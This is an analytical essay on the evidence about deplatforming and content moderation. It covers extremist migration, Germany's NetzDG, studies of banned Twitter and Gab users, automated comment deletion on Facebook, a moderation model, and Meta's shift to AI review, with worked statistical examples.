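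Violent Islamist groups are the clearest case of platforms acting on the same standard. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Digital Aftershocks* (2025) examines online mobilization and violence in the United States. According to WRGA News, it attributes these groups' shrinking online presence to official terrorist designations and platform enforcement, which together pushed them into smaller parts of the internet and limited their recruitment. The United States has no equivalent designation for domestic extremists. Moderation also doesn't account for the whole decline, because the Islamic State lost its territory in Iraq and Syria during this period.

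Olaizola Rosenblat's most serious objection to Mitts's account is that Mitts measured strictness by counting how many categories of content each platform's written rules prohibit. A platform with a long list of rules that it ignores would therefore count as strict, though extremists probably care more about which posts are removed. Large companies may also write longer rules because they have more lawyers. If so, the count partly measures size, and some of the relationship between size and strictness comes from the method.

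The trade-off may also have weakened since Mitts collected her data. X under Elon Musk combines a large audience with relatively loose moderation, and Telegram has grown large without becoming strict. In the invented example, if a site showed each post to 1,000 people and removed only 40 of every 100 posts, the group would average 600 readers per post and have no reason to go elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that extremists benefit from this change. *Threads of Hate*, by the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, tracked 65 accounts that Twitter reinstated after November 2022 and documented antisemitic replies under posts by such accounts. Straight Arrow News' *Which social media platforms act as ‘superspreaders’ of hate speech?* reports figures from GPAHE, a group that monitors extremism. By its count, the online following of identitarians, a white nationalist movement, grew by 70%,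 or more than 3 million followers, in three years. GPAHE blames weaker moderation, but the follower count doesn't show how much of this growth would have happened anyway.

The return to Twitter was slow at first. In ExTrac's data, links to Twitter on extreme right-wing channels rose several times in November 2022 but did not stay high. Most led to posts of interest to the movement, not to its own accounts. These data cover only the first weeks after Musk's purchase.

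Mitts's data also leave out WhatsApp, games with voice chat and the dark web, where a group's size or a platform's written rules may be a poor indicator of its appeal. Olaizola Rosenblat also asks whether identical rules on every platform would deepen resentment among people who already distrust institutions.

### Shared databases and the risk of censorship

Platforms already coordinate on terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and it now has nearly three dozen member companies. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds the hash of a propaganda video, the others can find copies on their own services without judging the video from scratch.

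This helps with the unofficial accounts that aligned rules miss, because a hash identifies the file regardless of who uploads it. But matching misses new material, and Featherman notes that the Islamic State has altered its material to confuse detection software. Speed also matters. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019, the gunman's video stayed on Facebook long enough for people to copy it to many other sites. GIFCT has since developed procedures for responding to attacks in progress. In *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, Stabile (2025) considers this a marked improvement.

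The system depends on large companies continuing to contribute. X reportedly left GIFCT's board in late 2024, and several founding members have cut their safety staff. Only YouTube publishes the number of hashes it adds, so outsiders cannot tell how much the database has deteriorated. TamTam was not a member when it expelled the Terrorgram channels. Stabile suggests that close monitoring and public pressure may work on some smaller sites that have not joined any formal scheme.

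Small companies may also lack the tools to enforce rules they agree with. Mitts points to ROOST, which offers them free, open-source software and shared databases for finding harmful content. TIME's *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing* also supports ROOST and GIFCT, arguing that extremists benefit when each platform acts alone. Shared tools would help a site like TamTam far more than one like Gab, which attracts users by removing less content.

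When platforms share moderation decisions, they also spread each other's mistakes. If one company wrongly adds a news report or a human rights group's footage to a common database, every member that relies on the match may remove it, leaving the poster nowhere else to share it. Mitts warns that centralized moderation gives a few actors too much power over speech, and wrongful removals already affect marginalized groups more often.

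The legal scholar Danielle Citron calls one such danger "censorship creep", and Evelyn Douek calls platforms that decide together "content cartels". Governments can widen the definition of terrorism that the databases rely on. In February 2025 the United States designated several drug cartels as terrorist organizations, and Stabile notes that senior officials had threatened to use counterterrorism powers against civil rights activists.

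Mitts still favors more coordination, as long as it does not restrict lawful speech. Olaizola Rosenblat finds this advice too brief to be useful, since the book explains why people disagree about what counts as extremism. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends that platforms cooperate to spot migration and that lawmakers distinguish harmful but lawful speech from illegal speech when they impose duties. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, so in the United States this distinction would largely leave companies to decide whether to remove it.

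## Do people become more extreme or more moderate after a ban?

"More extreme" can mean ruder language, more extreme beliefs, a wider gap between political groups, or violence. The studies of banned communities and influencers mostly measured how much people posted, where they posted and how rude they were. Critics who say bans radicalize people are making a claim about what those people believe and are prepared to do.

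Hostile language, extreme beliefs, violence and polarization do not have to change together. A polite person can hold extreme beliefs, and most people with extreme beliefs never attack anyone. Political groups can grow further apart through many small shifts, without anyone becoming an extremist. After a German law forced platforms to moderate more strictly, researchers found milder language and fewer attacks on refugees, but no change in what people thought of refugees.

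### A German law and attacks on refugees

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, became law in October 2017, after some 1.3 million refugees had arrived in two years and attacks on them had surged. Large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user's complaint. The law targeted posts, not accounts, so it tests stricter moderation in general. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) tracked the law's effects online, in crime records and in opinion surveys.

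The researchers collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee. After the law, tweets by followers of the far-right party AfD became about 5% less toxic compared with other users' tweets. The drop was 19% for the quarter of users who had been most toxic beforehand. The smaller figure is more reliable, because people selected for being unusually toxic during one period tend to become milder anyway. Twitter's archive also contains only tweets that were not deleted, so part of the drop comes from the removal of toxic tweets.

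The researchers measured violence using records of 10,080 incidents, most of them property damage at refugees' homes. They also found the locations of 34,389 people who had interacted with the AfD's Facebook page, which carried much of the country's anti-refugee content. If online hate contributes to attacks, the law should have had the most effect where many people had been seeing that hate. Attacks did fall more in towns with more AfD followers per head, by an estimated extra 1% for each standard deviation.

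That percentage probably understates the effect. The researchers transformed the number of attacks with the inverse hyperbolic sine. Coefficients on that scale can be read as percentages only when the numbers are large, and most towns had no attacks in most quarters. The estimated fall is 0.009, compared with an average of 0.12 on the same scale before the law, so it is closer to 8%. General support for the AfD does not explain the fall, since attacks rose in relative terms in towns with more AfD voters.

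A comparison with other countries also suggests a decline. The researchers built a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of 21 countries whose combined rate of hate crimes matched Germany's until the law. From 2018 to 2020, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. Lithuania oddly makes up 55% of the average, but the result held without it.

Attitudes toward refugees did not improve in a large household survey that asked the same Germans in 2016 and 2018 whether refugees were good for the economy, the culture and their own area. The answers of weekly social media users and non-users changed by similar amounts. But most of those users had probably never seen the AfD's page, and the estimates for AfD supporters alone are imprecise, so the survey could have missed a change among the page's audience.

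Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, argue that the law disrupted the channels that turn hatred into violence, which would explain how violence could fall even if opinions stayed the same. One such channel is coordination, and the estimated fall was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which is consistent with disrupted coordination. But the number of attackers is known for only 9% of incidents, and group attacks were more common in that sample, so the same percentage fall in both kinds would also have produced a larger figure for groups.

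Crime records include an attack regardless of which website the attackers used. Towns with many AfD followers saw fewer attacks, whereas they should have seen more if the law had driven angry people to Telegram and made them more dangerous there. People do not seem to have abandoned the regulated platforms either. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube gained about 8% more users in Germany than one would expect from their growth in other wealthy countries and the growth of Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia. But only Germany had the law, so the 8% may partly reflect other things that happened there at the time.

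Civil society organizations interviewed for *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech* were less positive, saying that the law had done little to make online hate rarer or less visible. Few people would notice a 5% fall in toxicity, so this impression is compatible with the data. Jiménez Durán and colleagues warn that they could not measure how much the law may have restricted free speech. Germany fell from third in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an index of freedom of expression based on expert opinion, but they do not know whether the law caused the fall.

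### People who stayed on Twitter

The best evidence on political views after a mass ban comes from people whom Twitter did not ban. For *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) surveyed 2,061 American Twitter users around the 2020 election. Respondents gave their account names and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers then collected their tweets from January 2020 to January 2022, a year on either side of Twitter's mass ban.

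To track views from day to day, the researchers scored each account by the average political lean of the news sites it linked to that day, using existing site scores that are negative for liberal sites and positive for conservative ones. In 2020, average account scores rose steadily across groups, from −0.043 for very liberal respondents to 0.120 for very conservative ones, so the measure ranks the groups correctly. An account's extremity is its score's distance from zero.

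To separate the ban from the attack on the Capitol, Buntain and Snegovaya paired each account with the Reddit account, out of 763,302, whose daily scores in 2020 had been most similar. This produced 762 pairs. They fitted an interrupted time series to each platform, with these results:

| Change after January 8, 2021 | Twitter | Matched Reddit accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity, immediate change | +0.031 | −0.031 |
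| Extremity, change in the trend | −0.030 | +0.020 (not significant) |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, per step on the seven-point scale | +0.009 | +0.010 (not significant) |

Right after the ban, Twitter users moved away from the political center by about the difference between The Washington Post and HuffPost. The gap between very liberal and very conservative users, who are six steps apart in ideology, widened by about 0.055, or a third of its 2020 size. Extremity had been rising before the ban but fell after this initial shift, and the researchers estimate that it returned to its earlier level within a few weeks.

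Respondents at both ends of the scale also posted more immediately after the ban and less as the year went on. Of the 1,778 accounts with tweets, 1,335 were still active when the researchers last collected data, in April 2022. Conservatives were the only group significantly less likely to remain active. The researchers collected no data between March 2021 and April 2022, so they cannot tell when the users of the other 443 accounts left, or whether some of the accounts had been suspended.

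The sizes in the table are less certain than they look. In the published model, extremity depends on terms that include

β₅·X + β₆·X·T

where X is 0 before the ban and 1 after it, and T is the time since the start of 2020. The jump on the day of the ban is therefore β₅ + β₆·T₀, where T₀ is the value of T on that day, and not β₅ alone, which is the 0.031 in the table. The paper gives T in days, but a trend of −0.030 a day would exceed the whole gap between very liberal and very conservative users within a week, so the researchers must have rescaled it. If T runs from 0 to 1 over the two years, the jump is about 0.016, and extremity would take until the end of 2021 to return to its earlier trend. If T is in years, there is almost no jump. The reported 0.031 is right only if T starts from zero at the ban.

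The Reddit comparison is weak as well. Twitter users' descriptions of their own politics predicted which news they shared, but not which news their matched Reddit users shared, so the matching did not pair people with similar politics. Reddit's Great Ban also fell in the middle of the year used for matching. The widening gap between liberals and conservatives may not be specific to Twitter, because the estimate for Reddit is almost the same size, though less precise. The results for extremity, however, differ between the platforms.

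The later drift toward the center may partly reflect who was still posting. An account counted as active if it had posted at any time in 2021, so someone who stopped posting in February stayed in the sample but did not contribute to the later averages. A score of zero is also roughly the position of "somewhat liberal" respondents. For people to their right, who make up more than half of the sample, becoming more moderate on this measure typically means sharing more liberal sources.

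Buntain and Snegovaya's data make lasting radicalization among ordinary Twitter users unlikely, though they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also found few signs of migration, with only 16 accounts linking to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the ban and 23 afterward. In the earlier *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, Buntain, Innes and colleagues found many users announcing to their mainstream audiences that they were joining such sites, which could have drawn others after them. The small number of links is only mildly reassuring, because people can move without posting any.

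### People whom Twitter banned

To avoid losing banned users' tweets, Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, found 30,444 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab and regularly checked which of them Twitter had suspended. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Twitter suspended 2,200 of them, including 745 who were posting on Gab. This design is better than looking up banned users afterward because it also records what they wrote on Gab before the ban.

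Mitts trained software on 124,000 hand-labeled posts to recognize hate against groups such as Jews, Muslims and immigrants, along with support for white supremacy. She combined the results into an index from 0 to 10. The banned users averaged 2.6 before their suspension, and their average was about 17% higher over the following 90 days.

Hate speech on Gab was rising in those months, so she also compared them with users whom Twitter had not banned. Within 30 days, the banned group's index rose 0.26 points (10%) more than that of all such users, and 0.45 points (17%) more than that of those who had posted similar amounts of hate speech. After 90 days, the first difference had shrunk enough that chance could explain it, and the second was borderline. As far as the data show, the effect lasted weeks or a few months.

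The bans cluster around two dates, in late September 2020 and early January 2021, while the comparison users were assigned random dates. Hate speech on Gab jumped after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, so some of the apparent effect of the bans may be a reaction to the attack. The hate speech index also picks up ordinary political talk. The words the software most strongly associated with white supremacy include "#maga" and "#trump2020", and it associated "china" and "virus" with hatred of Asians. Most categories of hate rose by almost the same amount, between 18% and 21%, which may reflect something they had in common, such as an increase in political posts.

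In a 2022 summary of the project, Mitts and the political scientist Jack Snyder report a more dramatic change: 762 banned users wrote more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab after the ban, while similar users who kept their Twitter accounts did not change. This analysis counted posts using keywords, so some of the increase is probably activity that moved from Twitter. Someone who had used both platforms would write more of everything on Gab after losing Twitter. The index is a better measure of whether people changed because it is an average per post.

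Mitts also examined whether banned users were more open to recruitment. These users mentioned the accounts of hate groups on Gab more often than before, and they became more than twice as likely to express anger at Twitter or frustration with moderation. The mentions don't show that users joined these groups, and no one has traced them into an organization. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, Mitts argues in her later book that extremist groups deliberately recruit people who resent their bans.

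### Grievance and exposure

Mitts's results are the main support for what one could call the grievance argument. Many conservatives already believe that technology companies are biased against them. A ban seems to prove it, and the banned person seeks out people who believe the same. Extremists then tell banned users that the ban is part of a campaign against people like them. Zhong and Zhang (2025) explain the psychology behind this in *Subdued but Unbroken*, a study of the Proud Boys' Twitter followers. People who draw part of their identity from a group tend to treat an attack on it as an attack on themselves, and they become more loyal in response.

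Fringe sites encourage the reaction. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how Gab has marketed a sense of persecution by "Big Tech" and invited banned users to "Get on Gab". According to ADL's *When Twitter Bans Extremists, Gab Puts Out the Welcome Mat*, the site often treats a wave of Twitter bans as a recruitment opportunity. Greer (2020), in *Weighing the Value and Risks of Deplatforming*, cites an ADL analysis in which Gab's share of new members more than doubled in months when Twitter carried out mass bans. Mitts also points to research from China, where people whose posts the government had censored became more likely to look for the forbidden information and to mobilize against the government. Losing an account on a private website is much less threatening than government censorship, so this research is better evidence that bans can provoke such a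 reaction than of how strong it would be.

The exposure argument is that a ban keeps outsiders from coming across extremist material. Mitts gives the example of Britain First, an anti-Muslim group that had more than 1.8 million Facebook followers when the company banned it in 2018. It moved to Gab and Telegram but could not rebuild its audience there.

This argument only works if seeing such material changes what people do. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) provides some evidence that it does. It compares American counties whose Twitter use differed because of where early adopters lived after a 2007 festival that helped popularize the site. Counties with more Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. Hate crimes also rose in the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims. News events that prompted both the tweets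 and the crimes could partly explain the second finding, but they would not explain the differences between counties.

Seeing less extremist content online does not necessarily change people's beliefs. According to Recode's *Does Banning Extremists Online Work?*, mentions of QAnon slogans such as "WWG1WGA" fell by between 46% and 88% across Twitter, Facebook and Reddit in 2021. But in early 2022 most Republicans still believed that Trump had won the 2020 election. They could hear that claim from politicians and on television, which platform bans did not affect.

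### Leaving without moving elsewhere

Experiments that pay people to stop using Facebook separate the two arguments, because volunteers lose their exposure without having a grievance. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts for money, and paid a randomly chosen group to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time offline, with friends and family or watching television. They followed the news less closely, and their views on political issues became less polarized, but their dislike of the other party did not fall significantly.

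The effect on political views may depend on the year or the people involved. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with more than 35,000 users for the six weeks before the election, but found effects on polarization close to zero. Neither experiment found that people became more extreme when they left, which is somewhat reassuring about the many banned users who disappear. But the volunteers were ordinary people who knew they could come back. A committed extremist who loses his account for good may react differently, and researchers could not ethically ban people at random to find out.

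A ban can also prompt members of an extreme movement to seek help leaving it. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum that helps men leave the "manosphere", a group of movements hostile to feminism. They looked at activity there in the 120 days before and after Reddit acted against three manosphere communities. Activity was 88% higher than expected after Reddit banned the incel forum r/Braincels in 2019, and 65% higher after it banned r/MGTOW, whose members advocate living without women, in 2021. The number of people arriving from manosphere forums also rose, by 95% after the first ban and 23% after the second. Quarantines had no clear effect.

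The expected levels came from a statistical model that estimated activity without the bans, using 48 forums with similar kinds of users, such as r/Conservative and r/cigars. Some of the extra visitors may have come because the bans were in the news, and others may have wanted to argue, although Russo and colleagues found no surge of toxic or malicious posts. Posting in a recovery forum is also only a possible first step toward leaving a movement. Still, the bans raised activity more than real-world events such as the 2018 Toronto van attack, for which the largest increase was about 33%. A study that followed only the men who moved to incel websites would have missed those who went to r/exredpill instead.

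### Which argument the data favor

The strongest evidence for grievance comes from a few hundred people who were already on Gab before Twitter banned them. Their posts became somewhat more hateful for weeks or months. The closest followers of hate groups that Facebook removed showed a similar, short-lived backlash. Toxicity also rose among members of r/The_Donald who followed it to its own site, but banned users on Gettr did not become ruder over time. The evidence for exposure covers far more people, from followers of removed Twitter accounts to residents of German towns.

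For the population as a whole, the data favor the exposure argument over the grievance argument. They do not settle whether bans increase violence, which may depend on very few people. A ban that makes 10,000 people slightly less interested in a movement and one person ready to kill could still do more harm than good. The German crime figures are the best available check, and they show a decline, but the NetzDG mostly led platforms to remove posts rather than ban users. Nobody has done a comparable study of hate crimes after platforms banned thousands of people at once, so the grievance argument remains a serious concern about the most committed users.

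Platforms could reduce resentment by making moderation more legitimate in users' eyes. Mitts's book recommends this, but Olaizola Rosenblat considers it aspirational at best, because people disagree about what counts as extremism or harmful content.

### When investigators lose sight of people

A ban may make someone harder to monitor even if it does not make them more dangerous. Greer cites Conor Climo, an American who came to the attention of police through his online conversations and his support for the neo-Nazi group Feuerkrieg Division. When they searched his house, they discovered materials for making bombs and signs that he was planning violence. Greer argues that if platforms had removed Climo from every site that police and informants could reach, he might have continued planning undetected. Researchers also lose information, and policymakers may underestimate a threat because the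 posts that would have revealed it are gone.

Moving to a fringe platform does not always hide people. Researchers were able to download tens of millions of Gab's public posts, and in the weeks before January 6, activists openly promoted the gathering on Gab, 4chan and Parler, where the authorities could have read their posts. Private, encrypted groups are a bigger problem. South China Morning Post's *Gab, MeWe, Telegram, Discord*, published after the January 2021 bans, distinguishes Gab and MeWe, where people mostly vented their frustration, from private Telegram groups, which were better suited to organizing action.

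Extremists can also hide on the large platforms. Recode reported that some of the most worrying organizing was still happening in private Facebook groups, where outsiders struggled to find it. Rebekah Tromble, who directs a research institute at George Washington University, told Recode that observers were so focused on national events that they were missing dangerous local organizing on fringe networks.

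No one has counted how many plots police discovered because a suspect was on a mainstream platform, or how many they missed because a suspect had left. Extremists who are left on a platform so that police can watch them can also reach new people there, while removing them could drive them into secrecy. Greer accepts neither risk.

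## Does it matter that a machine makes the decision?

Most of the bans whose effects researchers have tracked across platforms were deliberate decisions by people, such as Reddit's closure of r/The_Donald. Each happened on a specific date and took a lot from its targets at once. Automated moderation mostly consists of small, unannounced actions.

Small automated actions are hard to study because there is no single date before and after which to compare behavior, and platforms rarely reveal whom they acted against. Two studies from the summer of 2022 avoided these problems. One measured how Facebook users behaved after software deleted one of their comments. The other measured where people spent their time when software quietly hid rude posts from them. Neither followed punished users to another platform.

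### When software deletes a comment

Facebook's software gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, so readers see it only if they choose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. Authors who have recently broken the rules also lose the right to post for 24 hours.

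Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds as a natural experiment. A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold hardly differs from one just below it, so any difference in what their authors do next probably comes from the deletion. The threshold is not absolute, because users can report a comment that scored below it and other systems can spare one that scored above it. The researchers therefore calculated

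effect of deletion = change in later behavior at the threshold / change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 10% to 60%, and people just above it write on average 0.05 fewer rule-breaking comments than people just below it. The effect of a deletion is then 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer rule-breaking comments.

The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million US adults between June and August 2022. The table shows the effect on people who had not recently broken the rules, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The researchers counted a comment as rule-breaking if Facebook hid or deleted it.

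| Days since the deletion | Reduction in comments and posts | Reduction in rule-breaking comments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.0) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| 14 | 5.7 (2.2 to 9.3) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.20) |
| 21 | 4.0 (not significant) | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27) |
| 28 | 2.0 (not significant) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |

People just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments on average in the first week, and Facebook acted on 0.23 of them. Relative to these averages, a deletion cut people's activity by about a third that week and their rule-breaking by about half. After four weeks they were still breaking the rules less, but there was no longer a detectable drop in how much they wrote. Repeat offenders also broke the rules less, by 0.28 comments over four weeks.

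This is fairly good evidence that automated deletions do not cause large numbers of users to leave. People who quit Facebook stop writing there, so many departures would have caused a lasting drop in activity. A small number could still have gone unnoticed. The 28-day estimate is compatible with anything from ten fewer comments to six more. If people just below the threshold kept writing 13 comments a week, ten would be about a fifth of their 28-day total. That estimate also covers only 60,175 users, compared with 162,149 for the first week.

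The drop in rule-breaking may partly reflect users learning to phrase threats so that the software misses them. But in threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion also led the other participants to write 0.88 fewer rule-breaking comments. Facebook does not show readers that it has deleted anything, so these participants probably behaved better because they never saw the provocation. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

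Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or on anyone else in the thread. Authors may therefore change their behavior because of the warning that comes with a deletion. However, Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, and their authors may differ too.

Among comments the software deleted for their score, its confidence was lowest for those near the deletion threshold. If mistaken deletions provoked people into breaking more rules, as earlier research cited by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggests unfair punishment can, the effect should be easiest to see there. On average, people instead broke the rules less after a deletion. The study covers only one rule in one country, though, and one of its authors worked at Meta. Facebook had already hidden most of the comments just below the threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding, and the full effect of deletion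 may be larger.

### When software hides what people read

Moderation also changes the platform for people who have broken no rule. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this without any platform's help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their social media use. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random. The researchers did not tell them about the hiding, which lasted six weeks and usually happened within half a second of the page loading.

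The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3 on a toxicity scale, where 0.3 means that about three in ten human raters would call the content toxic. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show its users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

People with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (down 9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (down 7%). Their time on Twitter did not change significantly. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day (up 22%) on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. The estimated losses on the three filtered platforms, including Twitter, add up to about 2.3 minutes, so most of the lost time seems to have moved to the other sites.

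This is the clearest experimental evidence that removing content on one platform increases the use of others. But resentment cannot explain the shift, because no participants had lost posts or accounts and none knew about the filter. The platforms had become less interesting to them, so they would probably have responded the same way to any change that made the sites duller.

In a second experiment, 4,120 people saw a set of posts online, and those who saw more toxic ones were 18% more likely to open the comments. They did not necessarily enjoy the toxic posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, but not to read posts that merely contained swearing. Time spent on a platform is therefore a poor measure of how much its users like what they see.

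The shift was also small, under two minutes a day for people who spent almost an hour a day on the three platforms. The 38 other sites included Parler, but the main gains were on large, moderated ones. The filter was much stricter than real moderation, since Meta removes less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. The volunteers were heavy desktop users, and the share of Democrats among them was higher than among Twitter users generally. People who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it, which benefited other users. The toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

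Platforms may be reluctant to filter this strictly, because people with the filter saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Studies of how platforms rank posts, rather than remove them, differ on whether a milder feed has to lose users. In an experiment with 8 million people, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking system of a TikTok-like Indian app with random selection for a group of users. They saw 27% less toxic content but used the app 35% less. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a test on Bluesky in which two alternative feeds reduced people's exposure to contentious material and kept the experience positive. The findings are compatible, because random selection also shows people fewer of the posts they came for, such as cooking videos or cricket clips.

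### A neutral rule with unequal effects

Moderation may also discourage people whose posts it never acts on. Bao and Liu (2025) explore this with a mathematical model in *Spiral of Silence*. The title comes from a 1974 theory that people who believe they hold a minority opinion fall silent, which makes the majority look even larger.

In the model, users belong to one of two political groups of unequal size. Readers dislike both rudeness and posts from the other group. Writers post if they expect the reactions and their own enjoyment of writing to make it worthwhile. The software removes a share of the toxic posts from both groups and no other posts. Readers' attention is then spread over fewer posts, so each remaining one reaches more readers.

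Suppose that 70% of users belong to the majority, that readers care equally about politics and rudeness, and that a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases. In the model, a reader from the writer's own group likes a civil post with probability 1/2 and dislikes it with probability 1/4, a net gain of 1/4. For a reader from the other group the probabilities are reversed, a net loss of 1/4. The average value of a reader is then

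- for a majority writer, 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = +0.10
- for a minority writer, 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.25 = −0.10

Removing toxic posts gives both writers more readers. As a result, the majority writer posts more and the minority writer posts less, even though both were civil and the rule treated them the same.

This happens only within a certain range. Let α be the weight that readers give to politics rather than rudeness, δ the majority's share above one half, and ω the effect of a dislike relative to a like, from −1 to 0. The two groups move in opposite directions when α lies between

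(2 + ω) / ((1 + 2δ)(1 − ω)) and (2 + ω) / ((1 − 2δ)(1 − ω))

In the example, δ is 0.2 and ω is −1, so the range runs from 0.36 to 0.83. Moderation encourages civil writers in both groups below this range and discourages them above it. If a dislike hurts only half as much as a like pleases, the minority withdraws only when α exceeds 0.71.

The model matters for the migration argument because it shows how people could come to believe that neutral software is biased against them. A minority that sees its posts become rarer may blame censorship, and fringe sites advertise to people who feel persecuted. But Bao and Liu have no data on how strong the effect is. In their model, users cannot leave the platform and the software never removes a civil post by mistake. They also assume that every post has the same reach, whereas real platforms mostly show people what they are likely to enjoy. Adding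 such personalization to the model shields minority writers from hostile readers, but it also narrows their audience and can bring toxic posts back within each group.

### How many removals are mistakes

Moderation software makes mistakes, and because most posts break no rules, even a system that rarely errs can wrongly remove many posts. Suppose that 1% of posts break the rules, and that a system removes 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Of 10,000 posts, 100 break the rules, and the system removes 90 of them. It also removes 99 of the 9,900 permitted posts. So 99 of the 189 removals, or 52%, are mistakes, even though the system classifies 98.9% of all posts correctly.

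In general, the share of removals that are mistakes is

(1 − p)·f / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of posts that break the rules, r is the share of those that the system catches, and f is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Posts that break the rules | Share of them caught | Permitted posts wrongly flagged | Share of removals that are mistakes |
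|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 52% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 53% |

Flagging a tenth as many permitted posts makes a moderation system's flags much more reliable, while catching every violation barely helps. Rare offences are the hardest to police fairly. A system that works well against spam can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if a company uses it against something ten times rarer.

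Meta's published figures resemble the third row. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that, by Meta's count, the company wrongly removed more than 36.5 million pieces of content on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day.

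These figures combine removals by software and by people, so they don't show which makes more mistakes. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company's own reviewers judge a sample of removed items against its rules, so a post that the rules unreasonably forbid counts as a correct removal. The measure also doesn't cover closed accounts.

The average can hide poor results on sensitive topics. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. Suppose, using invented accuracy rates, that Facebook removed 200 million items for spam with 92% accuracy and 10 million for violence with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy would still be about 90%, even though four in ten removals for violence would be mistakes, which could include political comments the software mistook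 for threats.

Meta has also been removing less content since it relaxed its rules in January 2025, and Social Media Today points out that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes. Meta's filters now require higher confidence, which should also raise the share of removals that are correct.

A fault in moderation software can repeat the same mistake across a whole platform at once, whereas a careless human reviewer gets only some posts wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very short time in the last quarter of 2025.

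### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for content moderation over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply human reviewers. The company reported that in early tests, AI caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It said the AI could also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

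That spring Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Axios reporting cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

Meta says the change has made moderation more accurate. It told the Guardian in November that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Employees told the newspaper that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. According to Dupré, they also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, and that even knowing somebody at Meta often doesn't help.

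Both accounts could be accurate. An average improvement of 13% leaves room for worse results in some languages or on some topics, and a system can cover a language and still misjudge its jokes and insults. Even with a lower error rate, a system can make more errors in total if it makes more decisions. If reviewers judged a million posts and got 100,000 wrong, AI with a 13% lower error rate would get 87,000 wrong. But if AI were cheap enough for Meta to judge 1.2 million posts, the total would rise to 104,400. Total errors would exceed the reviewers' once the AI made about 15% more decisions than they did.

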